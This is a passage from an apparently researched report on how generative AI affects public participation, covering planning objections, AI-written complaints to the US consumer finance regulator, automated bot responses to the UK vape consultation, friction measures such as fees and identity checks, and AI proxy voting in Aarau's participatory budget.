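Under the PAS guidelines, a chatbot should establish the site address, the type of application and its reference number before drafting anything. It should use only sources it can verify, and admit when it can't confirm a policy or a legal case. The letter should separate facts, interpretation and the user's opinion, and leave out arguments that don't count in planning decisions, such as property values. The recommended length is 800 to 1,000 words for a letter about a planning application, and 400 to 600 words for each point in a local plan consultation. Each letter should have a footer disclosing the use of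 AI, and systems should not encourage automated mass submissions.

If AI companies follow this advice, it should help inexperienced people more than experts, who already know which arguments count. But PAS can only encourage companies to follow it, and people who want to flood a council can use a system that ignores the guidelines. The recommended length is also generous. Someone whose only concern is a blocked footpath could explain it in 80 words, but a chatbot aiming for 800 may look for other things to mention.

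PAS also wants chatbots to prompt users to remove anything they do not understand. This is a sensible defence against letters like the one ChatGPT padded with points about flood risk and heritage, but a user with little education may delete a correct reference to planning policy that a graduate would keep. It might be better for chatbots to explain each point in plain words and ask users whether it is true of their street.

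### Summaries by PlanAI

Some councils now use AI to read the responses as well. The University of Liverpool and the joint planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire developed PlanAI, a tool that summarises responses to consultations on local plans and planning guidance. These consultations help set the policies that councils later apply to individual applications.

The university trained a language model on 15 years of Cambridge consultation responses. PlanAI identifies the parts of each submission about a particular policy or subject, such as affordable housing. It then summarises all the submissions together by chapter, policy or site, and can map where comments come from so planners can see which areas have sent few. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post by MHCLG, the housing ministry that funded the work, describes the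 process.

In the first trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations, with 320 submissions in total, in 16 minutes. Planners took 18.5 hours to write their own summaries. Logging and summarising the submissions took them more than 60 hours in all, so the tool replaced less than a third of that work. The project team found no noticeable difference in quality between the AI and human summaries, according to Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations*. Planners still read every submission when they respond to it and make decisions.

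Five more authorities then tested the tool, and it cut the time for this part of the work by about 90 percent. But some spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool to get usable results. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) also reports that PlanAI attached some comments in Greenwich to the wrong policies, and that overlapping policies made comments harder to match.

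### Evening out eloquence, or erasing it

A summary of objections could reduce the advantage of good writers. If a consultant sends ten elegant pages about flood risk and a tenant sends two misspelt lines about water in the basement, the summary may put both under the same heading, so the decision-maker sees that flooding is an issue without being swayed by how well each person writes.

This works only if the tool recognises what the tenant is describing. The ministry advises councils to use clear policy names and a well-structured plan so that PlanAI can match comments to policies accurately. A letter that names the policy is presumably easier to match than one that describes a damp bedroom. If the tagging errors fall mainly on informal letters, good writers will keep an advantage that is harder to see. The ministry's two accounts do not compare errors by writing style, but a council could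 do so by submitting the same concerns in formal and everyday language and checking whether both versions reach the summary under the right policy.

Summaries can also lose the details that make a resident's comment useful. At one Boston-area hearing, a woman from Newburyport said that Boyd Drive already flooded and that nobody had assessed the impact on existing homes. A summary might reduce both her comment and a generic paragraph from ChatGPT to "concerns about flooding". Such local knowledge doesn't depend on education, so it may be the most valuable contribution a less advantaged resident can make. Planners still read the original letters, so they can see these details, but they will be more tempted to skip that reading as the number of letters rises.

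The Cambridge planners have given respondents some control. As people submit comments, a tool instantly shows them a summary, which they can amend before it goes to the councils. This protects anyone who reads the summary carefully, though it takes a little more time. Respondents can also refuse AI summarising. About 5 percent did so in the latest local plan consultation, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

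Councils also have to decide whether a summary should show how many people raised each issue. PlanAI does not weight views, and some of its early reports on themes did not distinguish issues that drew many responses from those that drew few, until the project team adjusted it. Without the numbers, readers cannot tell a widespread problem from one person's complaint, but including them gives a mass campaign back some of its advantage, even if every letter came from the same prompt.

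How a summary counts responses also affects how much weight each person gets. Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, an average of five each. If a summary counts comments, someone who uses AI to respond to all 40 policies in a plan is counted 40 times, while a neighbour who writes only about her bus stop is counted once. Counting the number of people who comment on each policy would stop one person from inflating any policy's total, but the AI user would still be counted under all 40.

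## AI-written complaints to the US consumer finance regulator

No published figures show who uses AI to object to planning applications in England, but American researchers have measured AI writing in a much larger collection of letters, the complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). This federal agency handles complaints about banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of how people repay their debts. It forwards most complaints to the company concerned, which should normally reply within 15 days. The company can pay money, give other relief such as correcting a credit report, or just explain its position. Until 2026 the CFPB also published the text of complaints if the consumers agreed.

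AI writing spread quickly in these complaints and was slightly more common in less educated areas. AI-written complaints also received relief more often, but it is much less clear who was behind them.

### Estimating AI use from pooled text

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024. They treated all the sentences from a given period as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimated the proportions, without trying to decide whether any particular complaint was AI-written.

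To do this, they needed to know how often words appear in each kind of writing. Complaints from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show how people write, and a language model can produce complaints for comparison. If α is the AI share of the pooled sentences, then for any word:

share of pooled sentences with the word = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a month's complaints, the estimated share of AI sentences, α, is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20 percent. The full method combines many words and uses the α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

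A single use of "meticulous" doesn't show whether the writer used AI, but over thousands of sentences, chance differences in word choice mostly cancel out. Programs that label individual texts can be badly unfair. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested seven widely used detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and they wrongly labeled more than half of the essays as AI-generated. An agency that used such a detector to reject letters would turn away many immigrants who had written their letters themselves.

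Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of text whose AI share they already knew. Its estimates were consistently about two percentage points too high. For example, it gave 17.1 percent when the true share was 15 percent. But the method can miss AI text that people have edited heavily, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound.

The estimated share of AI-written complaints was 1.5 percent before ChatGPT's release, a level that reflects false positives. It rose to 15.3 percent in August 2023, but only to 17.7 percent a year later. Growth may have slowed because most people who wanted the tool already had it, or because newer models were harder to detect.

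### Higher use in less educated areas

Liang and colleagues divided areas by whether their share of adults with a bachelor's degree was above or below the state median. They also compared highly urban areas with the rest.

| Areas compared | AI share of complaint text |
|---|---|
| Less educated | 19.9% |
| More educated | 17.4% |
| Less educated, highly urban only | 21.4% |
| More educated, highly urban only | 17.8% |
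| Highly urban | 18.2% |
| Less urban | 10.9% |

New technology usually spreads first among educated people, so even a small gap in favor of less educated areas is surprising. False positives are unlikely to explain the 2.5-point gap. Their overall rate was only 1.5 percent before ChatGPT, so nearly all of them would have to fall in less educated areas. The gap between urban and rural areas is about three times as large and follows the usual pattern, with urban areas ahead, so rural residents may be missing out.

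Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, found a similar pattern for language. They ran 1,134,512 complaints through a commercial detector with a very strict threshold and classed 9.8 percent as probably AI-written by March 2024. Early AI use was highest in ZIP code areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home, though the differences between areas had shrunk by 2024. The detector flagged almost no complaints from before ChatGPT, so it was probably not mistaking immigrants' English for AI writing.

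### Who in those areas wrote the letters

An area's average does not show which of its residents used AI. In the invented example below, graduates use AI more than non-graduates in both areas, but the less educated area still has the higher overall rate.

| | Graduates among complainants | Graduates using AI | Non-graduates using AI | All complainants using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated area | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
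| More educated area | 50% | 25% | 10% | 17.5% |

The percentages are also shares of complaints rather than of residents, so an area where few people complain could have a high AI share and still produce very few AI-written complaints per person. The public data contain no lasting identifier for each consumer, so researchers cannot tell whether AI users would otherwise have stayed silent, the question that matters most for the mobilisation view.

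Some of the letters may not be the consumers' own work. McKenna (2026), a fraud analyst, prepared *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers* with an AI model. He compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that 43 percent were word-for-word copies of at least one other. Many came from "credit washing", in which people dispute accurate records of bad debts as errors or identity theft until the credit bureau deletes them. Credit repair businesses do this for paying customers.

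One Fort Worth ZIP code had 12 copied complaints for every 100 residents, 23 times the national rate. The most common letter there had appeared in five states eight days before anyone in the ZIP code used it, so McKenna suspects that a local business used national software to file complaints for its clients. Another letter, apparently written by a chatbot, describes identity theft as a jolt to "the quiet humdrum of everyday life". It was filed 5,097 times, and 55 percent of those filings came from Texas. If researchers pool text without removing copies, one such letter can make AI use look higher across a whole area.

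McKenna notes that a shared letter doesn't prove a claim is false. Someone with a real error on a credit report may copy a letter for the same reason someone else asks ChatGPT. But a business that recruits clients in poorer neighbourhoods could produce the education gap even if no resident there used AI.

Surveys measure individuals' AI use directly, but those Shin and colleagues cite are from 2023 and 2024, too early to describe use in late 2026. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans using ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in July 2023 to 23 percent in February 2024, while another American survey found that 39 percent used generative AI. In Denmark, use reached 65 percent among marketing specialists and journalists, who write for a living and need the least help with a complaint. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that younger and less experienced workers were more likely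 to use ChatGPT. Occupation and age may therefore affect AI use in ways that an area's education level doesn't show.

Price was probably a small barrier to AI-written complaints, since free chatbots can write a one-page letter. People without much money were also already paying for letters. According to McKenna, sellers on Etsy and Gumroad charge $5 to $15 for packs that include the most copied letter.

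### Do AI-written complaints win more?

Among complaints made after ChatGPT's release, Shin and colleagues found that companies gave some relief in 49.3 percent of those probably written with AI and 39.9 percent of those probably written by humans. The gap could arise because people who use AI have different problems or are more persistent. To separate the effect of AI from these differences, the researchers used each ZIP code's internet access and its share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, and neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. Assuming these factors affected relief only through AI use, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points.

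That assumption is open to doubt because copied letters spread during the same years. El Paso, where many people speak Spanish at home, produced about one in seven of all copies of the most common template. McKenna found that 45.8 percent of complaints in the clearest template families won non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6 percent of other complaints. If templates spread fastest in areas with many Spanish speakers, part of the apparent AI effect could come from the templates, and a check on data from before ChatGPT wouldn't reveal this. Shin and colleagues controlled for the content of each complaint, which should reduce the problem.

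The experiments are more convincing about the effect of the writing itself. Participants acted as complaint handlers and read real complaints, some unedited and some that ChatGPT had made clearer, more coherent or more professional. They rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, from 1 to 7.

- Among 301 members of the public, editing raised the rating by 0.31 points.
- Among 303 graduates with experience in finance, it raised the rating by 0.32 points.
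- Among 406 people with finance experience who saw edited and unedited complaints of equal length, it raised the rating by 0.17 points.

In a pilot study, complaints that had actually won money scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not. The gain from editing was therefore roughly a third to three fifths of the gap between successful and unsuccessful complaints. However, participants usually saw a mix of edited and unedited letters, and the advantage might shrink once most letters are edited.

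Shin and colleagues call AI an equaliser because their model suggests that people who used it would otherwise have been less likely to win relief. These people may have had poor prospects because they write badly, which AI can fix, or because they had weak cases. The complaint data can't separate these two reasons, so the data are only modest evidence that AI helped disadvantaged people in particular.

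Writing style may matter less when an AI system makes the decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used language models to rewrite complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and social classes, then gave them to three AI systems that assign remedies. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but on the 1,000 complaints set aside for the main test, no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changing the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style. The systems were still inconsistent on individual complaints, and two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time.

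Priest also tested whether the authority could remove the advantage of good writing by having AI rewrite every complaint in one plain style. This cut the education gap by 94 percent and the class gap by 87 percent in one system, but reversed the age and education gaps in another. An agency would need to test this method on its own system before relying on it.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often AI rewriting changes important facts. Priest told the models to preserve every fact, but one AI auditor judged that 3.3 percent of the rewrites had changed something that could affect the remedy, such as an amount or who was responsible, and another judged that 11.7 percent had. The rewrites imitated another social group, which is more drastic than ordinary editing, so errors may be rarer in practice, but people who struggle to read the finished letter are the least likely to catch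 them.

### A personal remedy and a public decision

The uptake of AI in financial complaints probably overstates how far AI will bring poorer people into politics, because the motive to use it is much stronger for a complaint than for a public consultation. Someone who complains about a wrongful bank charge already knows about the problem and may get the money back, while someone who comments on a new bus network has to find out about the consultation first and will probably get the same buses whether or not they write.

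Complaints and consultations also differ in how writing affects the result. A company decides each complaint separately, so a better letter can help one person without directly harming another. In a consultation, people may want opposite things, and if everyone's letters improve equally, nobody's influence need change. Repetition matters differently too, since a hundred people with the same billing error each need their own refund, while a planning officer who considers only the merits of an objection needs to read a good point just once.

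Figures for AI use in complaints and in politics are hard to compare. Liang and colleagues estimate the share of complaint text that is AI-written, while Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate of the share of requests to Gemini that concern government. Even if few AI requests concern government, AI could still write a large share of the letters an agency receives, because most people rarely write to one.

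But the CFPB also uses complaints collectively, to spot risks in financial markets and decide which companies deserve attention. A group whose complaints are missing, or buried among copies, has less influence on those decisions even if each member gets a fair answer.

### Six million complaints

Complaints to the CFPB rose from 1.66 million in 2023 to 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88 percent of the 2025 total. Complaints about payday loans, which are small, expensive loans to people short of cash, also rose, to 73 percent above the monthly average for the previous two years, but there were only about 3,500 of them.

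If the published texts are representative, AI writing cannot explain most of the increase in 2024. Even if 18 percent of that year's complaints were AI-written and none of those would otherwise have been filed, the remaining 2.6 million would still be 58 percent more than the 2023 total. Copied letters were already common before ChatGPT, and McKenna traces a jump in 2022 to scripts that went viral on social media. Complaints doubled in 2025, and AI's role in that increase is harder to judge because newer dispute software can rewrite one letter thousands of ways.

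The CFPB's report says that AI lets "bad actors" flood the system. Chris Schmitz, whose team studied surges across government services, instead attributes the growth in complaints to ordinary people who finally had the means to complain, according to *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026), an article on an AI news site. Both explanations are probably true of some complaints, since a person with a real grievance may also use a template or pay a credit repair firm.

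The CFPB has responded mainly by making complaints harder to submit. In February 2026 it put pages of warnings on its website telling people to dispute errors with a credit bureau before complaining. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports experts' concern that the warnings would deter legitimate complaints. The CFPB has since required people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile number. It also tells third parties to disclose their involvement.

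A phone check takes most individuals a minute or two and makes mass filing harder. Having to dispute an error before complaining means another round of letters for an honest person, and the legalistic warnings may put off people with little education. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (2026) objects that the law creating the CFPB contains no dispute-first requirement.

Companies can also send complaints back without deciding them. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 as suspected fraud, and a single credit bureau made more than 90 percent of these returns. A consumer's chance of getting an answer may therefore depend partly on which company the complaint is about.

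In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the text of complaints because the accounts are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Journalists had used the texts to find stories about lenders, and Jacobs (2026) notes in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* that companies had long criticised their publication. Outside researchers can no longer use new complaints to check whether AI writing is still more common in less educated areas.

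## Automated responses to the UK consultation on vapes

US federal agencies such as the CFPB usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule before adopting it. *A Bias Towards Business?*, a 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters.

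Most of those rules attracted little publicity, but a controversial rule can draw millions of comments, many of which may be fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent more than 8 million comments, many in the names of real people without their consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used automated software to send more than 7 million under invented names.

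Six years later, a British consultation on vapes also received fake automated responses. The health department noticed and removed them, but they would otherwise have reversed the apparent balance of opinion.

### What the health department received

In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care opened an eight-week consultation on smoking and vaping. Among other things, it asked whether to restrict disposable vapes, which officials linked to a rapid rise in youth vaping. The department received 118,756 responses. It concluded that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them (76 percent) and analysed only the other 27,921, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

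Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained more details through a freedom-of-information request and published them in October 2026 in *Examining the nature of bot responses to public health consultations*, a short report in the journal Tobacco Control. According to Bot Mutiny's news article on the study, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 90,833 of the 90,835 automated responses answered only three of the consultation's 71 questions. More than 99.9 percent of those responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. None of the automated responses contained a written comment.

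If the department had counted every response, 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the genuine responses, 79.6 percent supported them and 18 percent opposed them. About 5,000 genuine responses and 91,000 fake ones opposed the restrictions.

The sender could have produced a tie with fewer than a fifth of the fake responses, because supporters outnumbered opponents by about 17,000 among the genuine ones. A smaller campaign with more varied answers might have been much harder to notice.

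### How the department detected them

The department looked for data that nobody filling in the online form by hand would produce. A program can leave such data by submitting answers directly instead of going through the questions in the form's set order. The department also found that many responses were duplicates sent at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses.

Unlike the AI-text detectors that wrongly flag non-native speakers, this method uses technical traces, which are the same whether a person writes poor English, borrows a template or writes like a lawyer.

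Outsiders cannot check how well it worked, though, because the department did not disclose its exact method. It refused Maani and Gilmore's first request for data on grounds of cost, then withheld technical and demographic data under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. Secrecy makes it harder for the next sender to avoid detection, but it also means that nobody can look for genuine people among the excluded responses. The department probably excluded few genuine people, since almost all of the excluded responses answered the same three questions in the same way.

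### Were they AI bots?

Several headlines attributed the responses to AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, reported that AI had created them, and The Guardian called the episode probably the first coordinated attempt to use AI to derail British health policy. The study itself describes bots and automated responses without naming a technology. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) also refers only to bots.

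There is no evidence that generative AI was involved. A short script that ticks three boxes and submits the form thousands of times could have produced everything the researchers describe. ChatGPT was almost a year old by then, so the sender could have used it to write the script, but the responses contain no text that a language model could have written.

Generative AI would make a similar campaign harder to catch. The consultation form had 27 text boxes, each allowing up to 300 words. In 2017, someone faking thousands of respondents needed templates, which leave repeated phrases. A language model can now give each invented respondent a different job, family and reason for opposing a ban. AI agents can also fill in forms page by page, as a person would. Maani told The Guardian that undetected campaigns are the real danger.

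### An unknown sender

Maani and Gilmore could not identify the sender, the motive or any commercial sponsor. They think the number and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and point out that the tobacco industry has organised mass responses before. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. But one person can also run a coordinated campaign, as the student in the net neutrality case did.

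The department required respondents to disclose links to the tobacco industry, because an international treaty obliges the UK to protect health policy from that industry's interests. It received 307 responses from people or organisations that disclosed such links, and disregarded their views when deciding policy. This made little difference on disposable vapes, since 64 percent of these respondents supported restrictions. The department did not ask about links to the vaping industry, which had more to lose. Maani and Gilmore recommend explicit questions about conflicts of interest, although anyone willing to invent 90,000 respondents would presumably also lie in answering those questions.

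Companies can also recruit real people. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26 percent of individual vapers' submissions to Australia's 2023 consultation on vaping reforms contained text from a template supplied by an industry-led campaign. These submissions are harder to judge than the British ones, because a vaper who copies a template may sincerely agree with it and have no other way to put the argument well. Excluding the submissions would silence citizens, but counting them without noting the template would hide who wrote the text.

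Officials may also suspect fraud too readily. An opinion piece in The Critic disputes claims that fake citizens were behind opposition to a proposed European vape tax. It argues that 18,480 responses is a small number for a tax affecting tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million people answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time in 2018. This doesn't prove that the vape responses were genuine, but people who smoke or vape have ordinary reasons to object. In the British consultation, genuine opponents said that disposable vapes help people stop smoking, and a fake campaign on their side makes their views easier to dismiss.

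### Who remained after the filter

Removing the automated responses stopped them from distorting the result, but the remaining respondents were still not representative of the public. The table compares the ages of people who responded as individuals with those of the UK population aged 13 and over.

| Age | Respondents | Population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 0.9% | 6.8% | 0.1 |
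| 18–24 | 6.3% | 9.7% | 0.6 |
| 25–34 | 18.6% | 15.8% | 1.2 |
| 35–54 | 47.6% | 30.8% | 1.5 |
| 55–64 | 15.1% | 14.9% | 1.0 |
| 65 and over | 10.5% | 21.9% | 0.5 |

The government wanted to protect teenagers from vaping, but only 248 people aged 13 to 17 responded. People in south-west England made up 16 percent of English respondents but 10.1 percent of the population, while Londoners were underrepresented. The published profile covers age and place but not income or education, so it cannot show whether poorer people, including poorer smokers and vapers, took part in proportion to their numbers.

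The department also processed responses from individuals and organisations differently. Software grouped similar written comments from the 27,025 individuals, and at least two officials reviewed the groups with sample quotes to decide on their themes. Officials sorted the comments from the 896 organisations by hand. This was a practical way to handle so much text, but it meant officials were more likely to read an organisation's argument than a private citizen's.

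Business was even more prominent at a later stage, when a House of Commons committee asked for written evidence on the resulting bill. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments, found that 31 of the 56 submissions came from organisations with known links to the tobacco or nicotine industries. That share, 55 percent, is close to the American pattern for little-publicised rules, and the organisations reached it without bots.

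### Surges across 11 jurisdictions

The vape consultation was an attack by an unknown sender, but most of the pressure that AI puts on governments seems to come from ordinary people. The best evidence is the collection of 84 surges by Schmitz and colleagues, who used an AI model with web search to look for affected services in 12 countries. The search covered 13 areas of government, including courts, benefits and public participation, and produced 2,288 candidates. A case had to meet three conditions:

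1. There was a specific, plausible way for AI to make the service cheaper to use, such as by drafting a complaint.
2. Official statements or other good sources showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
3. The government body, or a reputable source such as an established newspaper, publicly attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than 5% of the candidate cases met all three criteria. AI models did much of the searching and checking, and a researcher reviewed every case in the final collection. The 84 cases come from 11 of the 12 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

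Because of these rules, the collection is useful for seeing where officials and reporters think AI is causing surges, but it is a poor guide to how often AI does so. Only 25 cases include figures for demand over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused any particular increase, or how common such increases are. They did not include services where demand stayed flat, which a comparison would need.

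The third condition also favours services that accept free text, because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a letter but not in a ticked box. It therefore probably excludes some real surges. The vape consultation shows how a false one could be included, since a newspaper attributed those responses to AI without any sign that the sender had used it.

Submissions became longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50. Both happened in 42. German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. New cases there rose 55 percent in 2025, but there is no evidence that claimants' chances of winning improved.

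Schmitz and colleagues found that most cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. Some people tried to cheat, for example by using AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits in Brazil. A few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to the registrations of American voters. Schmitz and colleagues give no count for each motive, but because most cases were in good faith, a measure designed to stop a campaign like the one against the vape ban will mostly affect people with a genuine claim, complaint or opinion.

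### What governments have done so far

Governments responded explicitly to the surge in 56 percent of the cases, usually with small or non-binding steps such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues also found three kinds of more substantial response.

| Response | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for officials | 21 | Analysing comments on English local plans; detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil |
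| Added friction | 14 | Blocking IP addresses during a Japanese consultation |
| Small changes to the service | 13 | A South Korean service for checking whether court case numbers are real |

Japanese authorities also dismissed responses in batches in a consultation on the country's energy plan, as did German authorities in consultations on environmental impact. Australia's proposed freedom-of-information fees would be another form of friction.

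Such measures appear to have worked, in that no service in the collection collapsed, but Schmitz and colleagues did not measure their effectiveness. They expect governments to keep relying on friction because it is the quickest response.

### Why friction can fall hardest on poorer people

AI reduces the effort of writing a response, while friction adds effort of a different kind. The effect on unequal voice depends on who finds that added effort harder. Schmitz and colleagues, citing earlier research on bureaucracy, say that friction disproportionately deters poorer people, those with weak digital skills and other vulnerable users. They do not test this with their own data, and the effect probably differs between friction measures.

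A fee for each response would burden people with low incomes most, because the same charge takes a larger share of a small income. People who comment on public policy also get no money in return. A fee would be weak protection against a funded campaign, because a company with a product to protect might consider the expense small. At £1 per response, the sender of the vape responses would have paid about £91,000, and the 17,000 responses needed for a tie would have cost £17,000.

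Appearing in person takes time, travel and perhaps childcare. Time is more evenly spread than money, so requiring attendance should skew participation less than a fee would, although shift workers have less choice about when they are free than retired homeowners do. In the California cities that ended remote comments, the mix of speakers did not clearly change except in age. An in-person rule can completely exclude disabled people and carers.

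Identity checks add little burden in countries with mandatory digital identity systems, such as Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea. Elsewhere they can require a passport, a smartphone or a stable address, which poorer people and recent migrants are more likely to lack. Undocumented immigrants, who could vote in New York's participatory budgeting, might reasonably avoid any process that records who they are.

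Blocking IP addresses can exclude residents of a hostel or users of a public library, who may share one connection. Dismissing responses in batches does little harm if the authority answers a repeated argument once and applies the answer to everyone who raised it. But if it discards letters for resembling one another, it excludes people who relied on the same chatbot because they couldn't write their own.

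A fee can cancel the equalizing effect of an AI drafting tool even if it deters poorer respondents only moderately more than well-resourced ones. In the imaginary town with 300 well-resourced and 100 poorer respondents, the tool had cut the first group's advantage from four times as well represented to three times. Suppose the town then adds a fee that deters 20 percent of the well-resourced respondents and 40 percent of the poorer ones. That leaves 240 and 60, so the ratio is back to four. If the fee deters more than 40 percent of the poorer respondents and still 20 percent of the well-resourced ones, the town becomes more unequal than it was before the tool.

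Friction can also fail to stop automated responses. AI systems can now solve many of the CAPTCHAs that websites use to tell people from programs, and an organised campaign can pay for methods that CAPTCHAs don't block. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

### Remedies with a lower cost to participants

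The vape consultation is partly a counterexample to Moores, since respondents did not have to do anything extra for the department's filter to work. The filter worked because the department kept technical data about each response. Irish officials running a vaping consultation that winter collected no identifying information, so they could not identify any of the 15,821 responses as fraudulent, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). They took people's word that they lived in Ireland if they ticked a box saying so. Keeping technical data for a short time is a modest loss of privacy compared with showing a passport, but a filter like this will catch fewer campaigns as automated responses become more like human ones.

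Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services. It would let an authority limit each person to one response, so one sender could not pose as thousands. It could also fill in details the government already holds, which would save honest users work. The check has to confirm that the named person sent the response. Asking for a name and address would not have stopped the fake net neutrality comments, because many used real people's details. An authority could keep a paper or staffed alternative for people without digital identity, though this would take some staff time.

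They also suggest structured forms, because officials can process fixed answers faster than essays. The forms would help people who find long letters difficult, but on their own they would do nothing against a campaign like the one in 2023, which used only tick-boxes. Free-text questions are slow to analyse, but they make crude scripts easier to detect.

Governments can also use AI to read more responses. The UK government has built Consult, an AI tool that sorts consultation responses into themes, as PlanAI does for local plans. Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reports that the tool and human reviewers agreed most of the time, and that their differences barely affected the ranking of themes. The government runs about 500 consultations a year, which take around 75,000 days to analyse, and thinks the tool could save £20 million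 annually.

Sorting responses with Consult requires nothing extra from respondents, and it makes a fee or a word limit harder to justify. But a stable ranking of themes reveals little about a problem that only six people raised. The government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they will check the themes and how the tool sorted responses into them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. If officials keep reading organisations' submissions by hand, as they did for the vape consultation, organised interests would keep their advantage. Using the same method for organisations and individuals, and having officials read a random sample of individual responses in full, would reduce that advantage.

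Authorities could also remove much of the reward for flooding by not treating the number of responses as a measure of public opinion. The government's report on the vape consultation gave the percentage for and against each proposal, and a campaign can change these percentages by adding responses. The report also cited a poll in which 75 percent of British adults supported banning cartoons, bright colours and sweet names on vape packaging. Although the poll asked about different restrictions, a consultation result of 81 percent opposition to limits on disposable vapes would have looked suspicious beside it.

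An outsider cannot add 90,000 answers to a poll, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. But polls miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, and written comments are better for finding those.

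## AI votes for people who abstain in Aarau

A poll needs people to answer, but an AI proxy could in principle vote for people who do nothing. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated such proxies in *Generative AI voting*, using data from a real vote on a small public budget in Aarau, a Swiss city of about 22,000 people. The AI ballots had no effect on the real result.

AI votes rarely matched the ballots of the people they represented, but they often produced similar winners, especially under the counting rule Aarau used. They also did more to offset the effect of absence when they replaced less engaged people than when they replaced random absentees. But everyone the study treated as an abstainer had voted, so it provides little evidence about people who don't vote.

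### Aarau's vote

In 2023 Aarau let the public decide how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs (CHF). People submitted 161 ideas online, and city staff checked which were feasible and helped people improve or combine them. Thirty-three projects reached the ballot. People voted online over two weeks in June, each spreading ten points over at least three projects. Non-citizens and teenagers could vote too.

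*Stadtidee*, the city's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), reports about 1,700 voters against a target of 5,000, although the city had twice sent flyers to every household. Only 1,330 of them lived in Aarau, about 9 percent of the 14,310 eligible voters reported in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025). People who proposed a winning idea also had to carry it out themselves, which takes far more time and skill than voting. By the end of 2024 they had completed 9 of the 17 winning projects.

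### The method of equal shares

Most participatory budgets, like those in New York and Chicago, fund projects in order of votes. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters. A project can win only if its supporters can pay for it out of their own shares, and they can't spend that money again on other projects.

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six of them support Project A, which costs 60. Five of those six also support Project B, which costs 40. The other four voters support Project C, which also costs 40. If the city funds projects in order of votes, A and B use up the money, and C's four supporters get nothing.

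Under equal shares, each voter holds 10. A comes first because it has the most votes, and its six supporters pay 10 each. B's supporters then have nothing left, while C's four supporters have 40 between them, exactly C's price. A and C win, and all ten voters get something they voted for. This follows Majumdar and colleagues' description of the method, which takes projects in order of votes. If the method started with the project that costs each supporter least, B and C would win instead, so C would win either way.

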